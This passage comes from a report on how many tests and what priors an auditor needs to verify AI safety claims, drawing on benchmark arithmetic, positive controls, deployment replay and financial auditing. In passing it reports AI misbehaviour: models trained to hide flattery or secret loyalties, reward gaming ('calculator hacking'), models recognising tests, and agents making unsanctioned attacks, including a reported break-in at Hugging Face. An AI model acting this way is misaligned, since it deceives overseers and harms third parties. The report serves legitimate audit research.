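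The largest of these experiments directly measured what a short test misses. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. They collected five answers per prompt, then 150 per prompt in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, five per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
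| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in the run of 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Of these, prompts with no failure in the run of five | 790 | 214 |

The short test estimated the overall failure rate almost perfectly, but it missed 51% of Qwen's failure-prone prompts and 74% of Gemma's. Misses like these are expected when failures are rare. A prompt that draws a harmful answer in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of drawing none in five attempts, and still a 22% chance of drawing none in 150.

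The request claim concerns an average, so an auditor who can collect 1,500 answers should use 1,500 different requests. Repeating requests is worthwhile when the developer claims that *no* request of some kind works, or when users can keep trying. Among the prompts that got full help at least once in Larsen's experiment, the median expected number of attempts before getting it was two.

An auditor can test broadly first and then repeat selected prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the short run to rank the prompts that had not yet failed by how likely they were to fail. The top tenth contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. As with red teaming, the failure rate among prompts selected this way isn't an estimate for all requests.

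Errors by the automated judges probably inflate some of these counts. When one of the two authors rated 200 answers by hand, about one in five of those the judge had called failures were acceptable. With 150 answers per prompt, one mistaken label is enough to make a sound prompt count as a "hidden failure". Larsen found that a judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. Running the judge again helps little, because its errors are correlated too. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item on one benchmark were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The repetition experiments also used mostly small models, so their failure rates may be a poor guide to those of the most advanced models.

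### What existing test sets can support

Kaur's July 2026 preprint applies this kind of arithmetic to eight public evaluation suites. She works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, which may have a commercial interest in her conclusion that a skilled attack can be worth thousands of standard prompts. She calls the mathematics "elementary", and anyone can check her figures with a calculator, but the assumptions behind them deserve more scrutiny.

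Kaur assumes that a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and uses only the size of each suite to calculate the chance of noticing that a new version has halved this rate. The chance ranges from 14.9% with XSTest's 250 prompts to 59.3% with SafetyBench's 2,100. It is 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 prompts and 22.6% with AdvBench. If the model gives harmful answers 8% of the time, half the suites are large enough.

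Kaur uses "false certification" for the consumer's risk of a zero-failure plan, which is the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes because no failures appear in the test. With the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of passing. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 81.1% even with the largest suite. A set of 100,000 prompts would still miss a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 more than a third of the time. Kaur concludes that for failures this rare, developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

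She acknowledges two weaknesses in her comparison. First, neither end of the range comes from a test of harmful answers, because XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Second, the calculations treat all prompts as independent. If the prompts were clustered, the true probabilities of false certification would be higher.

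Kaur defends test sets against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If an auditor uses 520 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a run with no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A run with one failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because the auditor would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. On a logarithmic scale, the run with no failures is 1.4 times as strong as the run with one. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and a run with one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

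### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Kaur argues that a test's value depends on its *discrimination*, which is how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models. Calculating it requires the probability that a campaign draws out harmful behaviour from an unsafe model and the probability that it does so from an acceptably safe one.

In her example of a discriminating campaign, these probabilities are 90% and 10%, so the campaign finds nothing 10% of the time with an unsafe model and 90% of the time with a safe one. Finding nothing therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety (90% divided by 10%). An auditor who started with even odds would then put the probability that the model is safe at 90%.

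A second campaign also breaks unsafe models 90% of the time, but it breaks safe ones 85% of the time. It therefore finds nothing in 10% of unsafe models and 15% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is only 1.5. An auditor who starts at even odds and sees no finding becomes 60% confident that the model is safe. Five such campaigns without a finding give a combined ratio of 1.5 to the power of 5, or about 7.6, which is still less than one discriminating campaign provides.

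Kaur measures the same quantity in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One discriminating campaign that finds nothing provides 3.17 bits. An auditor trying to tell whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts to get as much evidence.

A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a clean result convincing, and it can also make a successful attack uninformative. If the second campaign succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model being unsafe is 90/85, or 1.06. The auditor has found a real failure but has learned almost nothing about whether the model is unsafe.

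All of Kaur's percentages are illustrative. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the campaigns are independent. Five discriminating campaigns would give a combined ratio of 59,049, but if all five teams use the same methods, they may all miss the same fault.

### Positive controls

An auditor can find out how often a procedure detects a fault by trying it on a *positive control*, a model known to have that fault. If the procedure misses the fault there, then finding nothing in another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks the fault. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their tests detect the faults in them.

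The same need arises in other kinds of audit. *SteerCheck* (2026), which examines methods for steering a model by altering its internal activity, sets its positive controls in advance and reports them first, because nobody can interpret a negative result before knowing that the test can be passed. The controls passed, but the results didn't hold up under a more conservative analysis.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in effect built a large collection of positive controls. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated varied texts for the model to complete.

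These rates make a single clean run weak evidence. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, a run that found nothing would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (1/0.645) with chat access and about 2.4 (1/0.42) with the best tool. False alarms would lower both numbers. The experiment doesn't measure them, because every model had a planted fault and the agent had to make ten guesses. To measure them, an auditor would also need a negative control, a model known to be free of the fault. Kaur considers the false-alarm rate the harder of the two rates to estimate. An auditor who can only put an upper limit on it can use that limit to estimate cautiously how well the test discriminates between models with and without the fault.

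A control is informative only if its fault resembles the one the auditor is worried about. The best tool in AuditBench found more than 80% of faults in models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It lost most of its advantage on models that were trained on examples and had the stronger training against confessing. Detection also varied by fault. With chat access, the agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Five repeats of the same procedure would all miss the deference habit about 21% of the time, compared with the 11% calculated from the average detection rate.

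The detection rate is also an estimate from a sample. An auditor who finds the fault in nine of ten control runs might report a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% interval extends down to about 55%. At that lower bound, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the likelihood ratio of a clean result would be about 2 instead of 9. The measured rate is also too high if the model under audit can recognise a test and the control can't.

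### From the test to real use

A test result with no failures applies to real use only if the mix of requests in the test can be related to the mix in real use. Otherwise, failures may be concentrated in requests that users often make but the test almost never includes, such as questions late in a long conversation.

One possible link between the test and use is a limit on how far their mixtures of requests differ. If no kind of request is more than five times as common in use as in the test, and the model answers it the same way in both, the failure rate in use can be at most five times the rate in the test. A clean run of 520 prompts, which bounds the test rate at 0.57%, then bounds the rate in use at 2.9%. To support the 1% request claim, the auditor would need a test bound of 0.2%, which takes 1,497 clean tests instead of 299. If some kind of request is missing from the test, no multiple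 of the test rate is sure to bound the rate in use.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows that the two sets don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble the requests of people who attack models, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

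Developers can link tests more closely to real use by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next answer, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. After release, they compared the predicted rates with those in real traffic.

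Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on the same categories. For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as replay.

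The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, so this method would require roughly the factor of five used in the example above. But for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual figure was 35.2. To allow for 21-fold errors like this one, an auditor would need about 6,300 clean tests to support the 1% claim. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

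The replayed conversations excluded business customers, software developers using OpenAI's programming interface, and chats with attached files, so the accuracy figures don't extend to those uses. Outside auditors usually lack such conversation logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They found the predictions weaker but still informative.

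## How does prior information change the sample size?

The 299-test plan for the request claim does not use what the auditor already knows. An auditor who tested the same model last month, or who has seen how carefully the company reviews incidents, has some idea of the failure rate before running any new tests. In a Bayesian audit, this knowledge becomes the prior, and the new sample only has to supply the evidence still missing.

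Statisticians often use a *beta distribution* as the prior over all failure rates from 0 to 100%, because they can update it by simple addition.

### Counting old tests and new ones

A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its density, which shows how plausible each failure rate p is compared with the others, is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

If a and b are both 1, the density is the same everywhere and the prior is *uniform*. A larger b makes low failure rates more plausible, and a larger a makes high ones more plausible. For the request claim, the calculation goes like this:

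1. The auditor chooses a prior, Beta(a, b).
2. The auditor tests n requests and finds k failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).
3. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which means adding the exponents. The posterior is therefore Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Each failure has added 1 to a, and each clean test has added 1 to b.
4. If a was 1 and there were no failures, the posterior is Beta(1, b + n). The probability that the failure rate is above 1% is then 0.99^(b + n).
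5. The auditor wants this probability to be at most 5%, so b + n must be at least 299.

The auditor therefore needs 299 − b clean tests. Under a uniform prior, b is 1, so the auditor needs 298, one fewer than under the zero-failure plan. The zero-failure plan guarantees that a model with a failure rate of 1% passes no more than 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian calculation gives a 95% probability that the tested model's failure rate is below 1%, provided the prior was reasonable.

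An auditor who starts with a uniform prior and sees 200 clean tests ends with a Beta(1, 201) posterior. If the auditor uses this as the prior for the next audit, 98 new clean tests are enough. Each old clean test saves one new test if it counts in full, but old tests often deserve less weight because the model has changed since.

Earlier failures increase the number of new tests needed. If one of the 200 earlier tests was a failure, the prior is Beta(2, 200) and the auditor needs 272 new clean tests. The single failure adds 174 tests, which is also the difference between the plan that allows no failures (299 tests) and the plan that allows one (473). The auditor still needs slightly fewer new tests than the 298 required without a record. If the failure had occurred among fewer than 174 earlier tests, the auditor would have needed more new tests than with no record.

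### What a uniform prior assumes

A uniform prior is very pessimistic about the developer, although it sounds neutral. It gives the request claim only a 1% chance of being true, because rates below 1% make up 1% of the possible range. Similarly, Derks (2023) points out in *Bayesian Benefits for Auditing* that when the tolerable error rate for company accounts is 5%, a uniform prior implies a 95% probability that the accounts are unacceptable. He suggests that an auditor who believes this might do better to check everything.

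Suppose instead that the auditor thinks the request claim is as likely to be true as false. A Beta(1, 69) prior expresses this, because 0.99^69 is almost exactly 50%. The auditor then needs 230 clean tests. If the auditor is 75% confident in the claim before testing, the prior is about Beta(1, 138) and the number of clean tests needed falls to 161.

These savings are modest because the auditor still wants 95% confidence at the end. The auditor also has to set the prior honestly, because a confidence level picked after working out how many tests the budget allows reflects only the budget.

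### How financial auditors use prior knowledge

Auditors of company accounts have faced this problem for decades. They cannot check every invoice, but they usually know something about the client's bookkeeping. Many of them combine this knowledge with a sample through the *audit risk model*:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement, which is an error large enough to matter. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. The auditor can change only detection risk, by testing more or less.

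For the ticket claim, suppose the auditor would regard 20 missing reviews among the 400 tickets as material. The auditor puts the inherent risk at 50%, and the control risk at 40% because the company has software that chases overdue reviews. Multiplying the two gives a 20% risk that 20 or more reviews are missing. To bring the audit risk down to 5%, the auditor needs a detection risk of 25%, which requires reading 27 tickets. Without the two risk estimates, the auditor would have to read 55. At three hours a ticket, the estimates save 84 hours.

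According to Derks, the main objection is that the risks influence one another, so auditors should not multiply them as if they were independent. At an AI company, the same staff shortage might cause people to skip reviews and ignore the reminders. If the control risk is 80% whenever reviews are going wrong, the auditor has to read 39 tickets instead of 27.

The multiplication itself is also open to question. Stewart, in a 2013 thesis quoted by Derks, calls the product an "incoherent hybrid" because it mixes a belief about the accounts with a test's error rate. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same answer as the multiplication with a Beta(1, b) prior and an unlimited supply of items, but not with a prior that allows only a sound and an unsound company. In that second case, if the prior risk is 50% and the detection risk is 10%, the product is 5%, but the probability that a company which passed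 is unsound is 9%. The product is the share of all audits in which an unsound company passes, whereas someone reading a clean report needs to know the share of passing companies that are unsound.

Auditors also disagree about how much weight to give their estimates. Derks compared the largest and smallest samples in several organisations' audit manuals, where the smallest applies to clients with low risk and good controls. The largest sample was 2.7 times the smallest at one Dutch public body and 15 times the smallest at an office of one of the four biggest accounting firms. If the largest sample were 60 items, the smallest would be 22 at the public body and four at the accounting firm. An auditor who checks four items has an 81% chance of finding no errors even if 5% of all items are wrong, so nearly all the assurance has to come from outside the sample.

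### Five ways to build a prior

Derks wants auditors to state such judgements openly as prior distributions. He and four colleagues describe five ways to do this in a chapter first published in 2021. Their examples all use a tolerable error rate of 5% and aim for 95% probability. The last column of the table shows the result under each prior if the auditor tests only 30 items and finds no errors.

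| Basis of the prior | Example | Clean items needed | 95% upper bound after 30 clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Every error rate is equally plausible | 58 | 9.2% |
| Probability that errors exceed the limit | The auditor puts it at 60% | 49 | 7.2% |
| Smaller sample allowed by the audit manual | The manual allows 32 items because risks are medium | 32 | 5.1% |
| Last year's audit | 58 clean items, each with a weight of 0.6 | 23 | 4.5% |
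| Comparison with outside data | Sales and costs of 100 similar companies | 50 | 6.6% |

The example based on last year's audit is the closest to a developer's track record. Last year the auditor found no errors in 58 items. This year 60% of the customers, products, quantities and prices are equivalent to last year's, so the auditor gives each old item a discount weight of 0.6. The 58 old items then count as 34.8, the prior is Beta(1, 35.8), and 23 new clean items are enough to bring the upper bound below 5%. A sample of 30 clean items would lead to a pass under this prior but to further testing under the other four, which leave the upper bound at 5% or higher.

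In some of the other examples, the prior rests on a weak argument. The 60% in the second row comes from a company where employees could switch off a control on busy days, and the control was a critical check for 60% of sales. But the share of sales that nobody checked is not the probability that more than 5% of the entries are wrong, because the unchecked entries could all be correct.

Using the prior based on the audit manual to justify the manual's sample size is circular. The auditor treats the 26 items that the manual allows them to skip as clean items already seen, then calculates that 32 more are needed, which is the number in the manual. The calculation does make the manual's assumption visible, so a client or regulator can ask why a "medium" risk rating should count the same as inspecting 26 items and finding them all clean.

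To compare the books with outside data, Derks predicts a company's costs from its sales, using figures from similar companies, and finds that the booked costs are 1.9% higher than predicted. He uses this difference as the centre of the prior for the error rate. However, a company can have higher costs than its peers without any bookkeeping errors. An auditor who predicted a model's rate of harmful answers from the rates of similar models would face the same problem.

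Building a prior also takes time, and Derks advises auditors to compare that time with the testing it saves. Avoiding 35 tests saves about half an hour if a person can judge each answer in a minute, but 105 hours if each item is a ticket that takes three hours. An auditor therefore has more reason to build a careful prior for claims about a company's conduct than for claims that a script can test overnight.

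*The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) notes that auditing standards require probability theory for statistical sampling but let auditors choose between Bayesian and conventional methods. Few auditors use the Bayesian ones.

### How much evidence justifies a release?

The 95% in these calculations is only a convention. Kaur derives a standard from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one. Her *loss ratio* is the first loss divided by the second.

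The expected cost of releasing the model is the probability that it is unsafe times the cost of an unsafe release. The expected cost of delaying it is the probability that it is safe times the cost of a delay. Releasing is no worse than delaying if

posterior odds that the model is unsafe ≤ 1 / loss ratio

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the evidence that the test has to supply:

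likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

The odds and the likelihood ratio here are for the model being unsafe, so evidence of safety lowers the ratio. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5% of the time, each harmless answer multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995.

Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a delay.

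| Prior odds that the model is unsafe | Likelihood ratio needed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1/100 | 915 |
| 1 to 10 | 1/10 | 458 |
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from odds of 1 to 10 instead of even odds halves the sample, to 458 tests. The loss ratio has the same effect as the prior odds because only their product matters, so 458 tests would also be enough for a regulator with even odds and a loss ratio of 10. Someone who wants a shorter audit can therefore argue either that the developer is trustworthy or that the harm would be mild. Lower prior odds save more tests when the harm is rarer. To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204 clean tests at even odds and 4,602 at odds of 1 to 10.

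These figures come from comparing two exact failure rates. If the auditor compares ranges instead, such as all rates up to 3% with all rates above it, the likelihood ratio becomes a ratio of average likelihoods, which depend on the prior within each range. Statisticians call this ratio a *Bayes factor*, and Derks and colleagues recommend it as a measure of audit evidence. In one of their examples, an auditor checks 99 purchase orders and finds no incorrect signatures. Under a uniform prior, the Bayes factor in favour of a rate of at most 3% is about 650. Under a Beta(1, 23) prior, under which the two ranges are about equally likely, it is about 40. The factor is larger under the uniform prior because a rate above 3% is then probably far above it, and 99 correct orders are much stronger evidence against such a rate than against a rate of 4%.

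### When the rule asks for no tests

At prior odds of 1 to 100, releasing the model and delaying it have the same expected loss before any test. Kaur's rule permits a release when the two are equal, so the regulator can release the model without testing it.

With the loss ratio at 100, a test is worth most at these odds, because the regulator has no reason to prefer either choice and even weak evidence would settle the matter. A perfectly accurate test would save, on average, 99% of the loss from a delay. Kaur's rule determines when the evidence is good enough for a release, but an auditor must also decide whether more evidence would be worth its cost. With 458 cheap automated tests available, more evidence would usually be worth collecting.

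Even stronger priors lead to absurd results. At odds of 1 to 1,000, the likelihood ratio could rise to 10 and the rule would still allow a release. Each harmful answer only doubles the ratio, because it is twice as probable at a failure rate of 1% as at 0.5%. The model could give harmful answers to the first three requests, bringing the ratio to 8, and still be released. Any sensible auditor would conclude that the failure rate is far above 1%, a possibility that the prior had ruled out.

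Factory statisticians found a practical answer to the same difficulty. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, considers a manufacturer who knows from past data how many faulty items a lot normally contains. If that knowledge were complete and normal quality was good enough, the cheapest policy would be to accept every lot uninspected. But sooner or later the process goes wrong, and the factory produces bad lots until someone notices. The data on normal production exclude these "outliers", so a prior based on those data excludes them too.

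Hald's solution is to set a fixed limit on the consumer's risk and choose the cheapest plan that meets it. He says the limit protects against outliers and ensures that some inspection always takes place. *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs* (1961), from the same Copenhagen institute, had already tabulated such plans. Dodge and Romig's older plans also follow this pattern. Hald admits that the choice of limit is largely arbitrary.

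For an AI model, an outlier could be a training run that introduced a new fault or a safety filter that someone accidentally switched off. If the auditor insists on a consumer's risk of 5% at a failure rate of 1%, the audit needs at least 299 tests, even if the developer has an excellent record. The prior can still help the auditor choose between the plans that meet this limit. An auditor who expects a true failure rate of around 0.1% may prefer the plan that allows one failure.

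A sampling plan can be efficient even when its sample size is far from ideal. In one of Hald's models for large lots, plans with half or twice the ideal sample size were still about 88% efficient or better, where 100% means the lowest achievable cost. Hald thought choosing the right model of the problem mattered more than knowing its parameters precisely.

### Checking a few claims in a long report

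A system card can contain dozens of claims, and an auditor may have time to check only a few. If those are true, how confident should the auditor be in the whole document?

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, answer this for AI-generated texts in digital libraries, but the calculation applies equally to a safety report. They assume that a report is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with a certain number of them. The reviewer checks a few claims at random and passes the report if all of them are true. The *predictive value of a pass* is the probability that a report which passed is reliable:

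predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the prior probability that the report is reliable, and q is the probability that an unreliable report passes. A reliable report always passes, because the reviewer is assumed to make no mistakes.

Suppose an unreliable report makes 10 claims, two of them false, and the reviewer checks five. The report passes only if both false claims are among the five unchecked ones, which has a probability of 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. If the report makes 80 claims, again with two false and five checked, the probability is 75/80 × 74/79, or 88%. The table shows the results for a prior of 50%.

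| Claims in the report | Unreliable report passes | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

If a report makes 80 claims, checking five and finding them all true barely moves the auditor from the starting point of 50%. As reports get longer, the share that pass rises from 61% to 94%, but each pass is weaker evidence. A developer could cause this by adding 70 true but trivial claims to a report that contains two false ones.

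The effect is much weaker if longer reports contain proportionally more errors, so long reports are hardest to check when only a very small share of their claims is false. When 20% of the claims in an unreliable report are false, the predictive value falls only from 82% to 76% as the report grows from 10 claims to 80.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these numbers on artificial documents assembled from claims that earlier researchers had labelled as supported or not. The close agreement was to be expected, because the simulated reviewers chose claims at random and never made a mistake, as the formula assumes. The experiments reveal little about how real reviewers would do with real reports. Some claims in a real system card also matter far more than others, so an auditor would do better to check all the important ones and sample the rest.

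A high predictive value can come almost entirely from the prior. If the auditor thinks the odds are 10 to 1 that an 80-claim report is reliable, the probability is 91% before any checks. Five successful checks raise it to 92%. An auditor who published only the 92% would lead readers to think the checks had established it.

Bańka and Chudziak also derive a threshold that the predictive value must reach before the auditor accepts a report. The threshold is the loss from accepting an unreliable report, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from accepting a reliable one. This is Kaur's rule in another form, and the required sample again shrinks as the prior odds that the report is unreliable fall. If the loss is 100 times the gain, the threshold is 99%. For the 80-claim report with two possible false claims, the auditor then has to check 72 claims at even odds, 55 if the odds that the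 report is unreliable are 1 to 10, and none if they are 1 to 100.

### When a sample reveals nothing about the rest

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved a result that seems to undermine sampling. If every item a process produces has the same known chance of being faulty, independently of the others, then the number of faulty items in a sample carries no information about the number among the rest.

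For the ticket claim, suppose the auditor knows that staff miss each review with a probability of exactly 2%. After reading 55 of the 400 tickets, the auditor should expect 2% of the other 345, or 6.9 tickets, to be faulty. This number is the same whether the 55 included no faulty tickets or five, just as a run of heads doesn't affect the next toss of a coin known to be fair.

Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, went through the proof again because two other writers had concluded from it that a sample contains no information about the lot it comes from. He showed that this doesn't follow, because the lot includes the sample. An auditor who finds five faulty tickets should therefore expect 11.9 in the whole set of 400 rather than 6.9. But a bad sample doesn't justify checking the remaining tickets, which Dodge and Romig's inspectors would do, because the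 remainder is no worse than it was before.

Mood's result holds only if the auditor is certain of the failure rate. Any doubt makes the sample informative, because failures in it are then evidence that the rate is higher than expected. The three priors below all have an average failure rate of 2% and differ only in how certain the auditor is.

| Prior for the failure rate | Expected faulty tickets among the unread 345, after no failures in 55 | After five failures in 55 |
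|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Beta(20, 980), fairly certain | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Beta(1, 49), uncertain | 3.3 | 19.7 |

The uncertain auditor learns a lot from five failures and has good reason to open the rest of the tickets. The fairly certain auditor, whose prior carries about as much weight as 1,000 earlier tickets, mostly attributes the failures to bad luck. If the company's review process broke down this year, the second auditor will be slower to notice.

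Production records suggest that such certainty is rarely justified. In Hald's experience, the failure rate usually varies from lot to lot even under normal conditions, and a beta distribution describes the variation rather well, except for outliers.

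## How much of a developer's track record should count?

An auditor who lets 200 old clean tests replace 200 new ones assumes that today's model fails about as often as the model that passed them. Any use of a track record assumes that the earlier system is similar enough to the present one for the old results to still apply. No formula can supply this assumption, so the auditor has to find out what the developer has changed and judge whether the change could affect the claim.

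### When old results carry over

If the developer has retrained the audited model slightly to make its answers shorter, most of its behaviour will probably stay the same. When Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, carrying over the previous model's rates did about as well overall as replaying real conversations. But a small update can have a large effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests before release had looked good, but none of them specifically tracked flattery.

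After a minor update, the auditor can easily rerun the 200 old requests. A harmful answer would be a warning, but finding none would be weak reassurance, since a model whose failure rate had risen to 1% would still give 200 harmless answers 13% of the time. Comparing the new answers with the old ones is a more sensitive test. If a fifth of the refusals have become partial answers, the old record is poor evidence about the new model, even if none of the new answers is harmful.

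Results are much less likely to carry over to a new generation of models. In AISI's simulated exercises, the rate of unsanctioned attacks rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% with GPT-6 Astra. An older model may have a clean record only because it lacked the skill to do harm, and that protection disappears as models improve.

An auditor could make the weaker assumption that the new model is no worse than the old one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes research that uses evidence for such an assumption to support reliability claims about a system that replaces an older one or moves to a new environment. For AI models, this evidence takes many tests to gather. By Kaur's figures, an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts per model to detect that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate, far more than the 200 tests that the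 track record could save.

Even when the old model's results no longer apply, the auditor can check whether the developer's earlier claims were true. Suppose auditors checked five claims about earlier models and all five were true. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the next claim is true is 6/7, or 86%. If the auditor expresses this as a beta prior for the request claim, the number of clean tests needed falls from 298 to 105. This is a large reduction from only five observations, and it is justified only if the earlier claims were about as hard to meet as the new one.

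The ticket claim is the best candidate for carrying over past results. If the same staff review incidents with the same software under the same policy, last year's reviews are good evidence about this year's. The auditor should still ask whether the workload has changed. A team that handles routine tickets well may not cope with an incident like the one METR investigated, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

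### The power prior

In the earlier accounting example, each item from last year's audit had a discount weight of 0.6, a compromise between counting it in full and ignoring it. Medical statisticians apply such weights through the *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000 so that new clinical trials could use data from earlier ones:

prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^weight × initial prior

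The initial prior is what the auditor believed before seeing any data. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains that a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 treats them like new data.

With a beta prior, each old result adds the weight, instead of 1, to a or b. If the auditor starts from a uniform prior and has 200 old clean tests, b becomes 1 + 200 × weight. For the request claim, b has to reach 299, so the auditor needs 298 − 200 × weight new clean tests. The table also covers records that contain failures.

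| Result of 200 earlier tests | New clean tests at weight 1 | At weight 0.5 | At weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 98 | 198 | 298 |
| One failure | 272 | about 288 | 298 |
| Five failures | 848 | about 600 | 298 |

The weight discounts bad results as well as good ones, so a developer with a clean record has a reason to say that the new model is much like the old one, and a developer with five failures has a reason to say that everything has changed. The auditor can guard against this by choosing the weight from a description of the changes before looking at the old results. A stricter auditor could count old failures in full and discount only the clean tests. With one failure in 200 and a weight of 0.5 for the other 199 results, the developer would then need about 370 new clean tests, more than a developer with no record would need.

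To express a 50% chance that the old results still apply, the auditor needs a prior that mixes two possibilities, rather than a weight of 0.5. Govindaraju and Jones (2008), in *Partially specified prior*, describe a version from factory inspection in which a lot is either good, with only the usual variation, or bad because something unusual has happened. For the request claim, suppose it is equally likely that the 200 old clean tests apply in full or that an update has raised the failure rate to some fixed level. The required sample size then depends on that level.

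| Failure rate if the update did harm | New clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 146 |
| 2% | 202 |
| 1.2% | 333 |

A rise to 3% would soon show up in the new tests, so the auditor needs fewer of them than the 198 needed under a weight of 0.5. A rise to 1.2% is so hard to detect that the auditor needs more tests than under a uniform prior, which ignores the record. Govindaraju and Jones point out that unusual causes are inherently unpredictable, so the auditor can't know which row of the table to use.

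### Can the data choose the weight?

Statisticians have tried to avoid choosing the weight by hand by giving it a prior and estimating it from how well the old and new data agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) showed that this estimate does not approach 1, even with large amounts of data that agree.

For the request claim, suppose the auditor considers all weights from 0 to 1 for the old tests equally likely, so that the average weight is 0.5. After 200 clean old tests and 100 clean new ones, the average rises only to 0.61, although the two sets of results agree perfectly. With an unlimited number of clean new tests, it would approach about two thirds. An auditor who estimates the weight this way needs about 185 clean new tests, compared with 98 if the old ones count in full.

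Five failures in the 100 new tests would lower the average weight to 0.27. According to *ANPP* (2024), which concerns clinical trials with several earlier datasets, the estimated weight tends to zero in very large samples if the old and new data differ at all, even by an amount that makes no practical difference. The same paper also cites a proof that, with suitable priors for the weight, its most probable value is close to 1 when the difference is negligible.

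*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) instead derives a single best weight for the old data, judged by how well the resulting prior predicts. That weight is 1 if the old data are fully compatible with the present system. But an auditor planning a sample has to know whether they are compatible before collecting the new data. The developer's description of what it changed is available at that point, so the auditor usually has to rely mostly on that.

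### Borrowing from other versions and other developers

If a developer has no record, the auditor might look at the records of similar companies. A *hierarchical model* does this by treating each AI model's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution. The auditor estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from the models already audited. The distribution is a strong prior for the next model if the spread is small, but if the spread is large, the auditor learns little from the other models and has to rely on new tests.

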